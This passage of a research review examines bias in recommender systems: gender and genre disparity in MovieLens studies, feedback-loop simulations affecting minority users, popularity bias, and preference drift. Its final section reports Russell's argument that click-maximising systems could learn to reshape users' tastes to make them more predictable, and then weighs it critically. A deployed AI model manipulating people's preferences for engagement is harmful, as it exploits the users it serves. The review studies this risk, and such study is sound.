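which is zero for a perfect match. For Steck's user, an evenly split list scores 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. A list with 86% romance scores almost exactly the same. Miscalibration therefore shows how wrong a list is, but not in which direction.

Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, wanted a measure with a direction. They define the "stereotype" score of a user as

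$$ST_u=D(p\,\|\,\bar P)-D(q\,\|\,\bar Q),$$

where $\bar P$ is the average history of all users, $\bar Q$ is the average of all their recommendations, and $D$ is a symmetric distance (the formula for miscalibration, averaged over both directions). The score is positive if the user's list is closer to the average list than the user's history is to the average history. For the system as a whole, they use the proportion by which the typical distance shrinks:

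$$ST=1-\frac{\text{average of } D(q\,\|\,\bar Q)}{\text{average of } D(p\,\|\,\bar P)} .$$

Ahn and Lin describe stereotyping as treating individuals as typical of a group such as men. But the averages in their formula cover all users, not the user's own group, so the score measures a pull toward the average of the whole population. On the invented service, romance makes up 30% of all viewing and, by assumption, 30% of all recommendations. A typical woman, whose viewing is 70% romance, is then at a distance of 0.34 from the average. An evenly split list is at 0.08 and gives her a stereotype score of about +0.25. A list with 90% romance is at 0.91 and gives her a lower score, about −0.57, even though it exaggerates her group's taste.

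Ahn and Lin tested five algorithms on 5,180 MovieLens 1M users, counting only ratings of 4 or 5 as likes. The pull toward the average was strongest for UserKNN, which removed 47% of the typical distance, and weakest for WRMF, which removed 7%. UserKNN nevertheless had the lowest miscalibration of the five.

Users over the age cut-off had higher "stereotype" scores than younger users with every algorithm, while women scored higher than men with some algorithms and lower with others. Miscalibration was on average higher for both women and older users. Users with atypical histories also had higher stereotype scores, and their lists were often more varied than their own tastes. Part of the difference in their scores comes from the formula, because its first term, $D(p\,\|\,\bar P)$, is also how Ahn and Lin measure atypicality. Atypical users would therefore score higher even if everyone's list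 were equally far from the average.

They also report that the algorithms amplified genres that the majority prefers. In this paper, they write bias disparity as $1-q/p$ and read positive values as amplification, but that formula is negative when a list amplifies a genre. The 2018 definition has the right sign.

### Newer models and other data

Recent studies have tried newer models more often than newer data. *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2025) compared men's and women's lists of 50 recommended films on MovieLens 1M. It measured how much each genre's average share differed between the men's and women's lists, then added up the differences. The total was 0.02 for UserKNN, 0.18 for matrix factorisation and 0.31 for NeuMF, which adds a neural network to matrix factorisation. Half the total is the share of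 one group's recommendations that would have to change genre to match the other group's, which is about 15% for NeuMF.

This comparison doesn't show whether the lists exaggerated gender differences or reflected them accurately, because it leaves out how much the men's and women's own choices differed. Those choices certainly differed somewhat, since *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) found that film ratings fit gender stereotypes well enough to predict a user's gender with high accuracy. The small gap for UserKNN isn't necessarily a good sign, because a system that gives everybody similar lists will always have a small gap. UserKNN was also by far the less accurate of the two, with an nDCG of 0.02 against 0.13 for NeuMF. Still, its small gap is hard to reconcile with the wider gap in the lists that Tsintzou and colleagues produced. The wider gap may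 reflect their focus on heavy users and only two genres.

Kheya and colleagues also checked the accuracy of ten-film recommendation lists on an older and smaller MovieLens dataset. Four algorithms were about equally accurate for men and women, but all four recommended more romance to women and more action to men. A company that audits only accuracy would miss this difference.

Results from outside film are less consistent. In *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation*, Mansoury, Burke and colleagues (2019) used reviews of 1,272 businesses by 1,355 Yelp users, whose gender they inferred from first names. Nearest-neighbour methods distorted preferences less than most model-based methods, contrary to Lin and colleagues' findings. Mansoury and colleagues attributed this to their data, in which every user had rated at least 40 businesses. Random recommendations had the lowest disparity between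 men and women, which is another reason to check accuracy before calling an algorithm fair.

In *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) studied another minority, children, who made up 4% of users in the MovieLens data, 7% in a dataset of books and 8% in one of music. They compared the genres in each user's history with those in the user's top 50 recommendations. With iALS, the same basic method as WRMF, the mismatch for books was 0.160 for children and 0.115 for the majority age group. The difference was small for films (0.054 against 0.047), and for music the children's lists fitted better than the majority's (0.042 against 0.050), so being in a minority did not by itself lead to worse lists. Children's tastes differed most from the majority's in books and least in music, where they also listened to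 more popular songs.

Ungruh and colleagues then trained the same algorithms on the children's data alone. For iALS, the mismatch rose from 0.160 to 0.210 for books, from 0.054 to 0.073 for films and from 0.042 to 0.060 for music. It should have fallen if the majority's data were simply drowning out the children's. They conclude that most recommenders need data from mainstream users to suit children. The child-only datasets were very small, though, with 218 users for films and 266 for books, so the test can't separate the effect of removing the majority from the effect of having less data. A simple list of the most popular items did fit children's genres better when only children's choices counted. The mismatch score has no direction, so it can't show whether the poorly fitting lists were too adult or too childish.

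Personalisation can also reduce the influence of majority tastes. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a news site that at first recommended its most popular articles to everybody. Anonymous visitors mostly read popular articles, while subscribers read a more balanced mix. When the site introduced personalised recommendations, anonymous visitors' reading became less concentrated on popular articles.

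### What one old film dataset can show

Tsintzou and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, Ahn and Lin, and Kheya and colleagues all used MovieLens 1M. The first two also selected their users by the same rule, so their agreement that UserKNN moved women toward action is closer to a check of the calculations than to two independent findings. Only 278 women met that rule, each having rated at least 90 action films and romances. The dataset also records only two genders and contains no streaming data, because its users joined in 2000.

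MovieLens ratings aren't really a record of choices either. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, studied 24,812 people who used the site between 2015 and 2018. Nearly half entered all their ratings in a single day, and more than 85% did so within five days. They were mostly recalling films they had already seen elsewhere. The site also used each user's earlier ratings to choose which films to show on the next page. The study covered a later version of the site, but earlier versions also used personalised predictions to choose films for users to rate.

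Because of this feedback loop, an earlier recommender may already have influenced a group's preference ratio. If it had shown women more romances, that exposure would account for part of their measured preference, and a later system that reproduced the ratio exactly would still have a bias disparity of zero.

The dataset can still show that a given algorithm, with given input, distorts a group's preferences, and in which direction. It can't show how large the distortion is on a current service. Nobody in these studies received the recommendations, so it also can't show whether anyone would have followed them.

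### Correcting the lists

The simplest remedy is to change the list after the system has made it. Tsintzou and colleagues propose a re-ranking method that swaps items until each group's recommendations have the same preference ratio as its choices. If a group is recommended too many action films, the method compares possible swaps, each replacing a user's lowest-ranked action film with the highest-ranked romance that missed that user's list. It makes the swap that loses the least predicted score, and repeats until the ratio is right. For two categories, no other set of swaps can remove the disparity with a smaller loss of predicted score.

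In the repeated simulation, re-ranking kept starting ratios of up to 0.65 roughly constant. Stronger preferences still grew, though much less than without re-ranking, because users were less likely to accept the items it swapped in. The method also corrects only the group's total, so it could leave one woman with too much romance and another with too little. Steck's form of re-ranking avoids this by matching each user's list to that user's own history. But *Calibrated Recommendations* points out that old preferences may no longer be relevant, and a list that matches the history exactly would still reflect them.

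Ahn and Lin tried changing the training data instead. They repeated some of the interactions of users with positive "stereotype" scores, up to a rate chosen separately for each algorithm, and retrained the models.

| Algorithm | Users with a positive score | "Stereotype" score, before and after | Miscalibration, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 93.5% | 0.471 → 0.467 | 2.79 → 2.81 |
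| ItemKNN | 74.5% | 0.215 → 0.237 | 3.87 → 3.86 |
| BPR | 66.4% | 0.164 → 0.160 | 4.69 → 4.82 |
| WRMF | 55.9% | 0.071 → 0.102 | 4.79 → 4.76 |
| NeuMF | 44.2% | 0.116 → 0.062 | 4.42 → 5.37 |

(BPR learns to rank the items a user chose above the ones they didn't.) Oversampling lowered the score for only three of the five algorithms, and only slightly for two of those, though Ahn and Lin call it effective. Miscalibration moved in the opposite direction from the score every time. The one large improvement, for NeuMF, came with much worse calibration and lower accuracy.

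Kheya and colleagues instead try to make men's and women's lists alike. They add the total genre gap to the quantity that the model minimises in training, with a weight that sets how much it counts against accuracy. On MovieLens 1M, this cut NeuMF's gap from 0.31 to 0.15. Its hit ratio, which measures how often the lists include something the user goes on to choose, also fell, from 0.91 to 0.83. Whether the smaller gap is an improvement depends on what the two groups like. On the invented service, where men's and women's tastes differ widely, identical lists would misrepresent at least one group. Kheya and colleagues accept that some differences are genuine, and suggest giving the gap more weight for jobs and housing than for films.

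They also tested SM-GBiasedMF, an existing model that uses adversarial training to keep its recommendations from depending on gender. Its genre gap was larger than that of ordinary matrix factorisation on all three datasets (0.26 versus 0.18 on MovieLens 1M).

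## What happens to minority users when the system is retrained on behaviour it has influenced?

In most simulations of repeated retraining, minority users' records come to look more like the majority's. The size of this shift depends on the algorithm, and a few algorithms make some minorities' records look less like the majority's. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users, so the results also depend on how the researchers assume people choose.

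Most of the MovieLens studies of gender and genre examined only the recommendation lists. Tsintzou and colleagues ran five rounds of recommendation and retraining, but with two groups of equal size. To learn what happens to a smaller group, researchers have to let its members act on their recommendations and then retrain the system.

### Running the loop

Simulations run the feedback loop in rounds. The system trains and makes a list for each user, a rule picks an item on the user's behalf, the item joins the user's record, and the system retrains. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, used a rule in which only an item's place on the list matters:

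$$\Pr(\text{user takes item } i)\propto e^{\alpha\times\text{rank}_i},\qquad \alpha<0 .$$

With $\alpha=-0.1$ and a list of ten, for example, the first item has a 15% chance and the tenth a 6% chance.

Suppose a woman on the invented film service has a record of 50 films, of which 35 (70%) are romances, but her recommendation lists contain only 55% romance. Over the next few rounds she chooses 20 films from those lists, 11 of them romances, which brings her record to 46 romances out of 70 films, or 66%. The next model will learn from this record, although she would still choose romance 70% of the time if she could pick from the whole catalogue.

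Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave their simulated users tastes of their own. At each step, user $u$ takes the item with the highest value of

$$n^{-0.8}\times P_{ui},$$

where $n$ is the item's position on the list and $P_{ui}$ is the part of its value to the user that the user can judge in advance. On average that part is 98% of the true value, so these people know almost exactly what they like. Position still counts for a lot. The tenth item has to look more than six times as good as the first ($10^{0.8}\approx 6.3$) before anyone will choose it.

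Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders in simulated worlds of 100 users, adding ten new items at every step, and averaged the results over ten such worlds. Four of the recommenders were realistic: a popularity list, matrix factorisation, a system that matched items' attributes to users' profiles, and one that relied on users' friends. The fifth recommended at random, and the sixth was an ideal system that ranked items by their true value to each user. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 time steps, but the two training schedules it describes have 100 steps each. In one, the system trains once, after 50 steps. In the other, it trains at every step after the tenth.

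Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. Two people with 50 films each and ten in common score 10/90, or 11%. They then compared this overlap with what the same two users would have had under the ideal system, since people with similar tastes should share some items.

With a single round of training, users became slightly too similar to their nearest neighbours, then drifted back to the ideal level. With constant retraining, this similarity rose above the ideal level for every system except the random one, and it kept growing without a matching gain in users' enjoyment of what they chose. Randomly chosen pairs of users also became too similar. The popularity list increased their similarity most, followed by matrix factorisation and the friend-based system, and the attribute-based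 system increased it least.

The losses were unequal. With every algorithm, the users who fell furthest short of the enjoyment they would have had under the ideal system also tended to be the ones who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these may be people with minority tastes, whom a model with few dimensions describes badly. They did not test this by defining a minority and following it, and the pattern across individuals does not show which of the two problems caused the other. Because the tastes in this model never change, it can show that people behave differently but not that they want different things. (Other models let the tastes themselves move.)

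### How popular items become more popular

Popularity bias is the tendency of recommenders to give popular items too many places, even on the lists of people who don't care for them. Mansoury and colleagues show how it can build up. Let $|D|$ be the number of records in the data and $\bar P$ the average popularity of the items in them. If users add $K$ new records from lists whose items are more popular by an amount $\theta$, the new average is

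$$\frac{|D|\,\bar P+K(\bar P+\theta)}{|D|+K}=\bar P+\frac{K\theta}{|D|+K}.$$

Say the invented service has 50,000 viewing records, for films with an average of 100 viewers. Each of its 1,000 users then takes one film from lists that average 150 viewers. The average rises by 1,000 × 50/51,000, or about 1, to 101. If the lists stay 50 viewers ahead of the records, it reaches about 117 after 20 rounds. (This leaves out the extra viewers that each film gains along the way.)

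The result depends on $\theta$ staying above zero, which is an assumption about the algorithm. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, tested it on eight algorithms and a popularity list, over 50 rounds on each of four datasets of films, music and products. Popularity bias generally grew, and consumption concentrated on fewer items in almost every case, but by very different amounts. BPRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, had a strong and growing preference for popular items, while iALS, the most accurate in the long run, had little.

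Even iALS, which avoided the blockbusters, almost never recommended the least popular items, so Stinson's reader of medieval Persian medical texts would probably do badly with it. Two re-ranking methods that move less popular items up the list kept working through all 50 rounds on MovieLens, as long as Holzleitner and colleagues weighted them heavily. On a very sparse dataset of product reviews, they sometimes made little difference.

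### Women's and men's film records over 20 rounds

Mansoury and colleagues ran the clearest simulation of a demographic minority, using all 6,040 people in MovieLens 1M. The 4,331 men supplied 753,769 ratings and the 1,709 women supplied 246,440. They simulated 20 rounds of the feedback loop with each of three algorithms: UserKNN, BPR and a list of the most popular films.

With all three, the genre mixes in women's and men's records moved closer together. The women's records approached the starting average of the whole population, three quarters of whose ratings came from men, while the men's records moved slightly away from it. By the end, women's records had also moved further from their starting point than men's had. The women's stored profiles had assimilated to the majority, but Mansoury and colleagues say explicitly that the system's representation of people's taste changed, not the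 taste itself. They add that later models may then fail to capture what people really like.

Some of this convergence would happen with almost any recommender. A popularity list offers nearly the same films to everyone, so men's and women's records have to converge. Recommending random films would also bring them closer, because both groups would add the same mix of genres. Mansoury and colleagues did not run a random system for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the convergence under UserKNN and BPR comes from the algorithms' own bias. Women also started with shorter records, averaging 144 ratings against men's 174, and the same number of new films changes a short record more.

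The men's taste also drifted slightly, which suggests that the women weren't simply adopting it. Both groups may have been moving toward the genres of the most popular films, which men had done more to make popular. The narrowing gap differs from what Tsintzou and colleagues found for UserKNN, but they looked at only two genres, and two groups can diverge on those while converging across all 18.

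### Local music in small countries

*Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger simulation, based on 11,776 users of the music site Last.fm from different countries and about 100,000 tracks from 2018 and 2019. It examined what happened to local music, meaning tracks by artists from the listener's own country, which made up 18% of listening at the start. In each of 100 rounds, every user added one of ten recommended tracks to their listening history.

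NeuMF, the neural version of matrix factorisation, reduced the share of local music in users' records by 19.5%, from 18% to roughly 14.5%. A popularity list reduced it by 22.5%, MultiVAE (another neural model) by 10.5% and BPR by 7%. ItemKNN and LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and tracks, had no significant effect on the average share.

Results for individual countries vary much more. The table shows how much local music's share of users' records changed after 100 rounds, relative to its initial share. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

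| Country | Users | NeuMF | MultiVAE | ItemKNN | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1,064 | −29.5%* | −0.4% | +7.2% | −3.5% |
| Poland | 1,040 | −46.7%* | −23.6%* | +28.5%* | +12.3% |
| Finland | 420 | −35.0%* | −19.0% | +16.0% | −0.8% |
| Italy | 222 | −56.6%* | −53.1%* | +49.6% | +48.6%* |
| Japan | 101 | −66.5%* | −18.5% | +18.7% | +10.0% |

Italian listeners' local music fell by about half with MultiVAE and rose by about half with LightGCN. If listening to Italian artists is typical of Italians, the MultiVAE result is assimilation and the LightGCN result is exaggeration, even though both models started from the same data on the same people.

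Lesota and colleagues give Finland as an example of a poorly represented country whose users are most affected by the loop. Finns are among the most affected on their measure of how far the whole country mix in a user's record has shifted, but that measure gives only the size of the shift, not its direction. The share of domestic music in Finnish users' records fell significantly only with NeuMF and with the popularity list (−53.4%). Finland also isn't especially small in this dataset, with more users than Norway or Italy and more tracks than most of the countries studied. Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway had fewer users than Finland and smaller shifts, perhaps because people there already listened to less domestic music and more from the US.

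Some of the music that replaced local music came from countries other than the US, since in most countries the local share changed more than the US share. The averages also hid differences between users. ItemKNN kept the average local share almost constant but shifted individual users' country mix more than any other personalised model, so some people gained local music while others lost it.

NeuMF was the least accurate of the personalised models in the first round, with an nDCG of 0.08 against 0.26 for ItemKNN. Lesota and colleagues ran every model with its default settings, and a poorly tuned model can end up recommending what is popular everywhere. The large losses with NeuMF may therefore come more from this set-up than from the method.

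### Fewer differences between people, or less variety for each

Women's records can move toward the average without becoming less varied. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, separate the two effects by placing each film's genre, $g$, and each user's favourite genre, $p$, on a line. Most users and films are near the middle, and users far from it have niche tastes. A film of quality $q$ is worth $q-|p-g|$ to a user. Users know a film's quality and genre only roughly, so they rely partly on the recommender.

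If $\mu_j$ is the average genre that user $j$ consumes and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the genres around that average, the two measures are

$$\text{inter-user diversity}=\operatorname{Var}(\mu_j),\qquad \text{intra-user diversity}=\text{average of }\sigma_j^2 .$$

Anwar and colleagues define the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity, so the bubble can shrink without anyone seeing a wider range of films. Suppose one person watches films at −6 and −4 on a scale, and another watches films at 4 and 6. Their averages are −5 and 5, so inter-user diversity is 25, and intra-user diversity is 1. If the first person switches to films at −3 and −1, and the second to films at 1 and 3, inter-user diversity falls to 4 and intra-user diversity stays at 1. The filter bubble effect falls from 25 to 4 only because the two people have become much more alike.

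This is roughly what happened in their simulation, which had 1,000 users and lasted 100 rounds. Compared with no recommendations, the three recommenders that learned from past consumption made users much more alike in what they consumed, but hardly changed how varied the average user's consumption was. The average hardly changed because people with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range while those with niche tastes consumed a wider one. The system kept steering niche users toward mainstream items, which added variety to their consumption but also made it more like everyone else's.

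The pull came from using popularity as a sign of quality. Films near the middle get more views because more users are near the middle. When Anwar and colleagues instead told users each film's true genre and quality, users stayed closer to their own tastes than they did without recommendations.

Anwar and colleagues also tried comparing each film's views only with those of other films in its genre. This gave everyone more variety but still moved people's averages toward the middle. Users got better films than they would have found alone, but the films fit their taste less well. Whether this trade is bad for niche users depends on how much of a film's quality people agree on. Anwar and colleagues assume that they agree on a large part of it. Chaney and colleagues include no shared quality in their model, so a user benefits from a popular item only as far as it suits them personally.

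### How often people follow recommendations

In the simulations by Mansoury and colleagues and by Lesota and colleagues, everything that users add to their records comes from a recommendation list. This matters more than it may seem. Suppose the invented service's lists are only slightly biased, so that a woman's list is 90% based on her recent record and 10% on the average for the whole service, which is 30% romance. She takes a share $a$ of her films from the list and finds the rest herself, choosing romance 70% of the time. Her record then settles at a romance share of

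$$h=\frac{0.1\times0.3\,a+0.7\,(1-a)}{1-0.9\,a}.$$

If she takes every film from the list, $h$ is 30%, so a small bias eventually removes all trace of her own taste. If she finds 5% of her films herself, $h$ is 44%. It rises to 59% if she finds 20% herself, and to 66% if she finds half, which is close to the 70% she wants. This is because the films she finds elsewhere keep giving the system evidence of what she likes.

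The loop can even correct a mistaken profile if people's reactions reveal their tastes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulates two groups with the same average interest in a video. At first the system underestimates one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users then click according to their real interest, and after 50,000 steps the error has almost disappeared. Rich hoped this would happen in Grundy. It can't happen in the simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, because the rule for picking an item doesn't depend on what the user likes, and the simulated user's rating depends only on the user's and the film's average ratings and chance.

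*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the loop made individual shoppers' purchases more varied. The team changed its interpretation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), which simulated two years of listening by 366 Last.fm users and of shopping by 1,021 Amazon customers. It tested eight recommenders that retrained at least once a month, and varied the share of items that users took from the recommendations (0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%).

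At the end of the two years, users who had followed more recommendations generally had more varied records, especially in music. But within each run, variety fell over time, however many recommendations users followed. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop steadily narrows what people consume. However, variety also fell when users followed none of the recommendations, and the recommender can't have caused that decline.

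The decline may come from how these users choose for themselves. When they ignore the recommender, 40% of the items they consider are popular ones, 40% are their own past favourites and only 20% are unfamiliar. The measure of variety may also contribute, because it is based on how evenly people spread their listening over the artists they have played. Someone who plays only two artists equally often gets a perfect score, and scores tend to worsen as people replay their favourites.

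The effect on similarity between users depended on the dataset. On Amazon, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled similarity when users went from taking no recommendations to taking only recommendations. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and ItemKNN reduced similarity slightly. Music listeners in this simulation mostly went back to artists they already knew. Barlacchi and colleagues do not report results for minorities, although both datasets include users' age and gender.

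Records from a real shopping site fit the idea that it matters whether users accept recommendations. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) compares 1,910 customers who tended to follow recommendations with 1,910 who tended to ignore them. The variety of items recommended to the followers fell from 1.0945 to 1.0882 on the study's scale, but barely changed for the others (1.0992 to 1.0989). The drop is only 0.6%, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, since customers chose whether to follow recommendations.

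### Users who leave

All the simulations of minorities so far keep their users to the end. In reality, people who get poor recommendations can stop using a service, and then they no longer supply the data that might improve it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of group $k$ from one round to the next as

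$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k ,$$

where $b_k$ is the number of newcomers, $R_k$ is the group's average error, and $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as the error rises. If each of two groups gains 1,000 newcomers per round, a group that keeps 80% of its users settles at 5,000 and one that keeps 60% settles at 2,500. The second group now supplies a third of the data instead of half, so a model that minimises the average error pays it less attention, and more of its members leave.

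Even two groups of equal size can become unequal in this way. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a system must choose one number for all users. Half of them want −1, which we can think of as only romance, and half want 1, or only action. The best compromise is 0, which has a squared error of 1 for both groups. If chance makes the romance fans 51% of users, the compromise moves to −0.02. Their error falls to 0.96 and the action fans' error rises to 1.04. With $\nu(R)=e^{-R}$ and equal numbers of newcomers, the romance fans make up 51.1% in the next round. Their lead keeps growing, at first by about a tenth per round, until the system offers only romance.

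That outcome can happen only if serving one group better means serving the other worse. This conflict is weaker when a recommender has a separate vector for every user. Ungruh and colleagues even found that most recommenders suited children better when they were trained on adults' data as well.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* gives a starker example, in which 1,000 users start in two groups of nearly equal size. Only one item is on offer, and average interest in it is 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. Anyone who doesn't get the recommendation leaves, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group shrinks from 504 people to 89. Offering a second item that this group liked would have kept more of them.

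The system can collect less data about a group even if nobody in it quits. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that a group with less accurate profiles gets less relevant recommendations and so uses them less.

Hashimoto and colleagues gathered evidence from people using a different kind of software, a keyboard that suggests the next word. They trained versions of it on tweets in which African-American English made up between 10% and 90% of the data. Each crowd worker used one version to copy out ten tweets in either African-American or standard American English, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. Hashimoto and colleagues used 1,000 responses to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink.

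They also tested a training method that gives extra weight to the examples a model handles worst, without knowing who belongs to which group. Among workers assigned to copy text in African-American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the keyboard from 70% to 85%. If those shares held and newcomers arrived at a steady rate, the group would eventually double in size. But nobody in the test actually stayed or left, and the assigned dialect wasn't necessarily the workers' own.

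Some users could leave a recommender without leaving the service. Holzleitner and colleagues summarise a simulation by Buhayh and colleagues in which people could switch from a general recommender to one that specialised in a single niche genre. Both the fans of niche items and the suppliers of those items did better than when everyone had to use the same system.

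## Can recommendations change what people want, and does the system gain from changing it?

In theory, recommendations can change what people want, and a system rewarded for long-run engagement can gain from this. Simulations have produced both results, but only with simulated users whose tastes the researchers had designed to change. Experiments on real people mostly show changes in what they choose, which can happen without any change in what they want.

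Most of the simulations of minority users kept tastes fixed, so only the system's records of those users could drift. In the models in this section, each recommendation can also change the user's tastes.

### When tastes settle and when they run to an extreme

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in an item by a number $\mu$, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. In their simplest drift rule, interest changes each time the system shows the item:

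$$\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\,\mu_t+b .$$

Here $b$ is a constant push, and $k$ sets whether existing feelings grow or fade. After $t$ rounds, interest is

$$\mu_t=\left(\mu_0+\frac{b}{k}\right)(1+k)^t-\frac{b}{k}.$$

If $k$ is positive, interest moves away from the balance point $-b/k$ toward an extreme, unless it starts exactly at the balance point. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at the balance point wherever it starts.

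Suppose the invented film service keeps showing romances to a fan, whose interest starts at 1, and a sceptic, whose interest starts at −1. The constant push is 0.1 for both.

| Round | Fan, $k=0.2$ | Sceptic, $k=0.2$ | Fan, $k=-0.2$ | Sceptic, $k=-0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | −1.10 | 0.90 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 1.66 | −1.22 | 0.82 | −0.46 |
| 3 | 2.09 | −1.36 | 0.76 | −0.27 |
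| 4 | 2.61 | −1.54 | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 3.23 | −1.74 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Jiang and colleagues use the formula $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$ to convert interest into a chance of clicking. With $k=0.2$, the fan's chance of clicking on a romance rises from 73% to 96% in five rounds, while the sceptic's falls from 27% to 15%. With $k=-0.2$, both move toward 62%. The same recommendations can therefore make two people's interests diverge or converge, depending on the sign of $k$, which nobody has measured for a real service.

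Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest degenerate if it ends up arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that a weak form of this occurs if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. These conditions are very mild. Even a taste that keeps returning to neutral because the user gets bored can meet them, and a rare run of changes in the same direction will eventually carry it past any limit. For interest to reach an extreme and stay there, high interest must also rise on average and low interest must fall on average.

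Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user who saw five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. A click changed the user's interest in an item by a small amount, and ignoring the item changed it by the same amount in the other direction. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed both their lists and the user's strongest interests to five items. The fifth, which recommended at random, changed interests much more slowly. For about half of the items, Jiang and colleagues had set the amount below zero, so a click lowered interest, and strong feelings tended to fade. They are therefore wrong to state that interest in every item must run to an extreme in this simulation.

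Their best remedies were continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that no item is recommended endlessly. But when the system already knew the user's interests, random exploration through a little added noise sped up the drift, because it turned up items the user became attached to even faster.

### Preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add drifting tastes to matrix factorisation. If the match between a user's vector and an item's vector is $s$, the system predicts that the user will like the item with probability $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The user's real probability is slightly more extreme:

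$$\pi(s)=\sigma(s)+\gamma\,\alpha(s)\,r(s),\qquad r(s)\approx 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}.$$

The user's sensitivity, $\gamma$, is between 0 and 1, and $\alpha(s)$ keeps the resulting probability between 0 and 1 (it is $1-\sigma(s)$ for positive scores and $\sigma(s)$ for negative ones). The drift function $r$ is strongest at scores of about ±0.7 and fades for firm likes and dislikes. For an item with a score of 0.5 and a user with a sensitivity of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like it, but the real chance is 79%. The system then raises the score, but the real chance is still higher than the new prediction.

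Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the item vectors span every dimension, the only resting point of this process is a user vector of all zeros, which means no preferences. From any other starting point, each update lengthens the vector on average. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every positive score rises and every negative score falls. In simulations with MovieLens films and Yahoo songs, the predicted chance of liking an item moved toward 1 or 0, and moved faster for more sensitive users.

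These results follow from the direction of the drift. With $\gamma=0$, the system's predictions are right on average and the user's vector does not change. If exposure made feelings slightly milder instead, the same algebra would shrink the vector toward zero, as long as each update was small. The model also defines a user's real taste in terms of the system's current estimate, so users have no original taste to return to.

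Amplification acts on each person's own leanings, so a man who slightly likes romance would come to like it more and become less like a typical man. It exaggerates group differences only because most members of a group start out leaning the same way.

The same team ran a three-week trial at Facebook, with 37,000 users in each of two groups. For every user, more than 25% of the videos they had seen over a week contained borderline nudity. For one group, the team multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The trial didn't measure users' tastes, so it can't confirm the drift rule, but it suggests that giving people more and more of what they have been watching isn't always good for engagement.

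### The argument that predictable users are worth more

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that some systems have a reason to change people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that algorithms built to maximise clicks will learn to make people "more predictable in their clicking behaviour". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, compares this with the way culture and propaganda have long moulded people's preferences to suit those in power. The argument doesn't require the software to understand or intend anything, but it does need five premises:

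1. The service rewards the system for engagement over a long period.
2. Recommendations can change what a person wants.
3. People with certain tastes click more, or more predictably, than others.
4. The extra clicks from a changed person outweigh the clicks lost while changing them.
5. Training can discover this.

Suppose a woman clicks on 50% of the romances she is shown and 40% of the action films, and that seeing ten action films would raise her rate for action to 80%. Over 30 recommendations, showing her only romances would get 15 clicks on average. Showing her only action films would get 20, with 4 from the first ten and 16 from the other twenty. Over 12 recommendations, though, romances would get 6 clicks and action films 5.6. The system gains from changing her taste only if it is rewarded for clicks over at least 14 recommendations.

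A user can also be predictable without being engaged. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable, which would raise the score of a system graded on the accuracy of its predictions but lower the score of one graded on engagement.

Russell's argument that tastes change rests mostly on scale. In a 2022 interview with the World Economic Forum, he said that hundreds of nudges a day can move people "a long way" in their beliefs and preferences. A blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people, but doubts that current ones do. It argues that any gain from making someone more predictable would be lost in noise and outweighed by the much simpler gain from showing people what they already like. If extreme political videos get clicks today, a system will recommend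 them even if they don't change viewers' preferences, so the recommendations alone don't show that the system is changing people.

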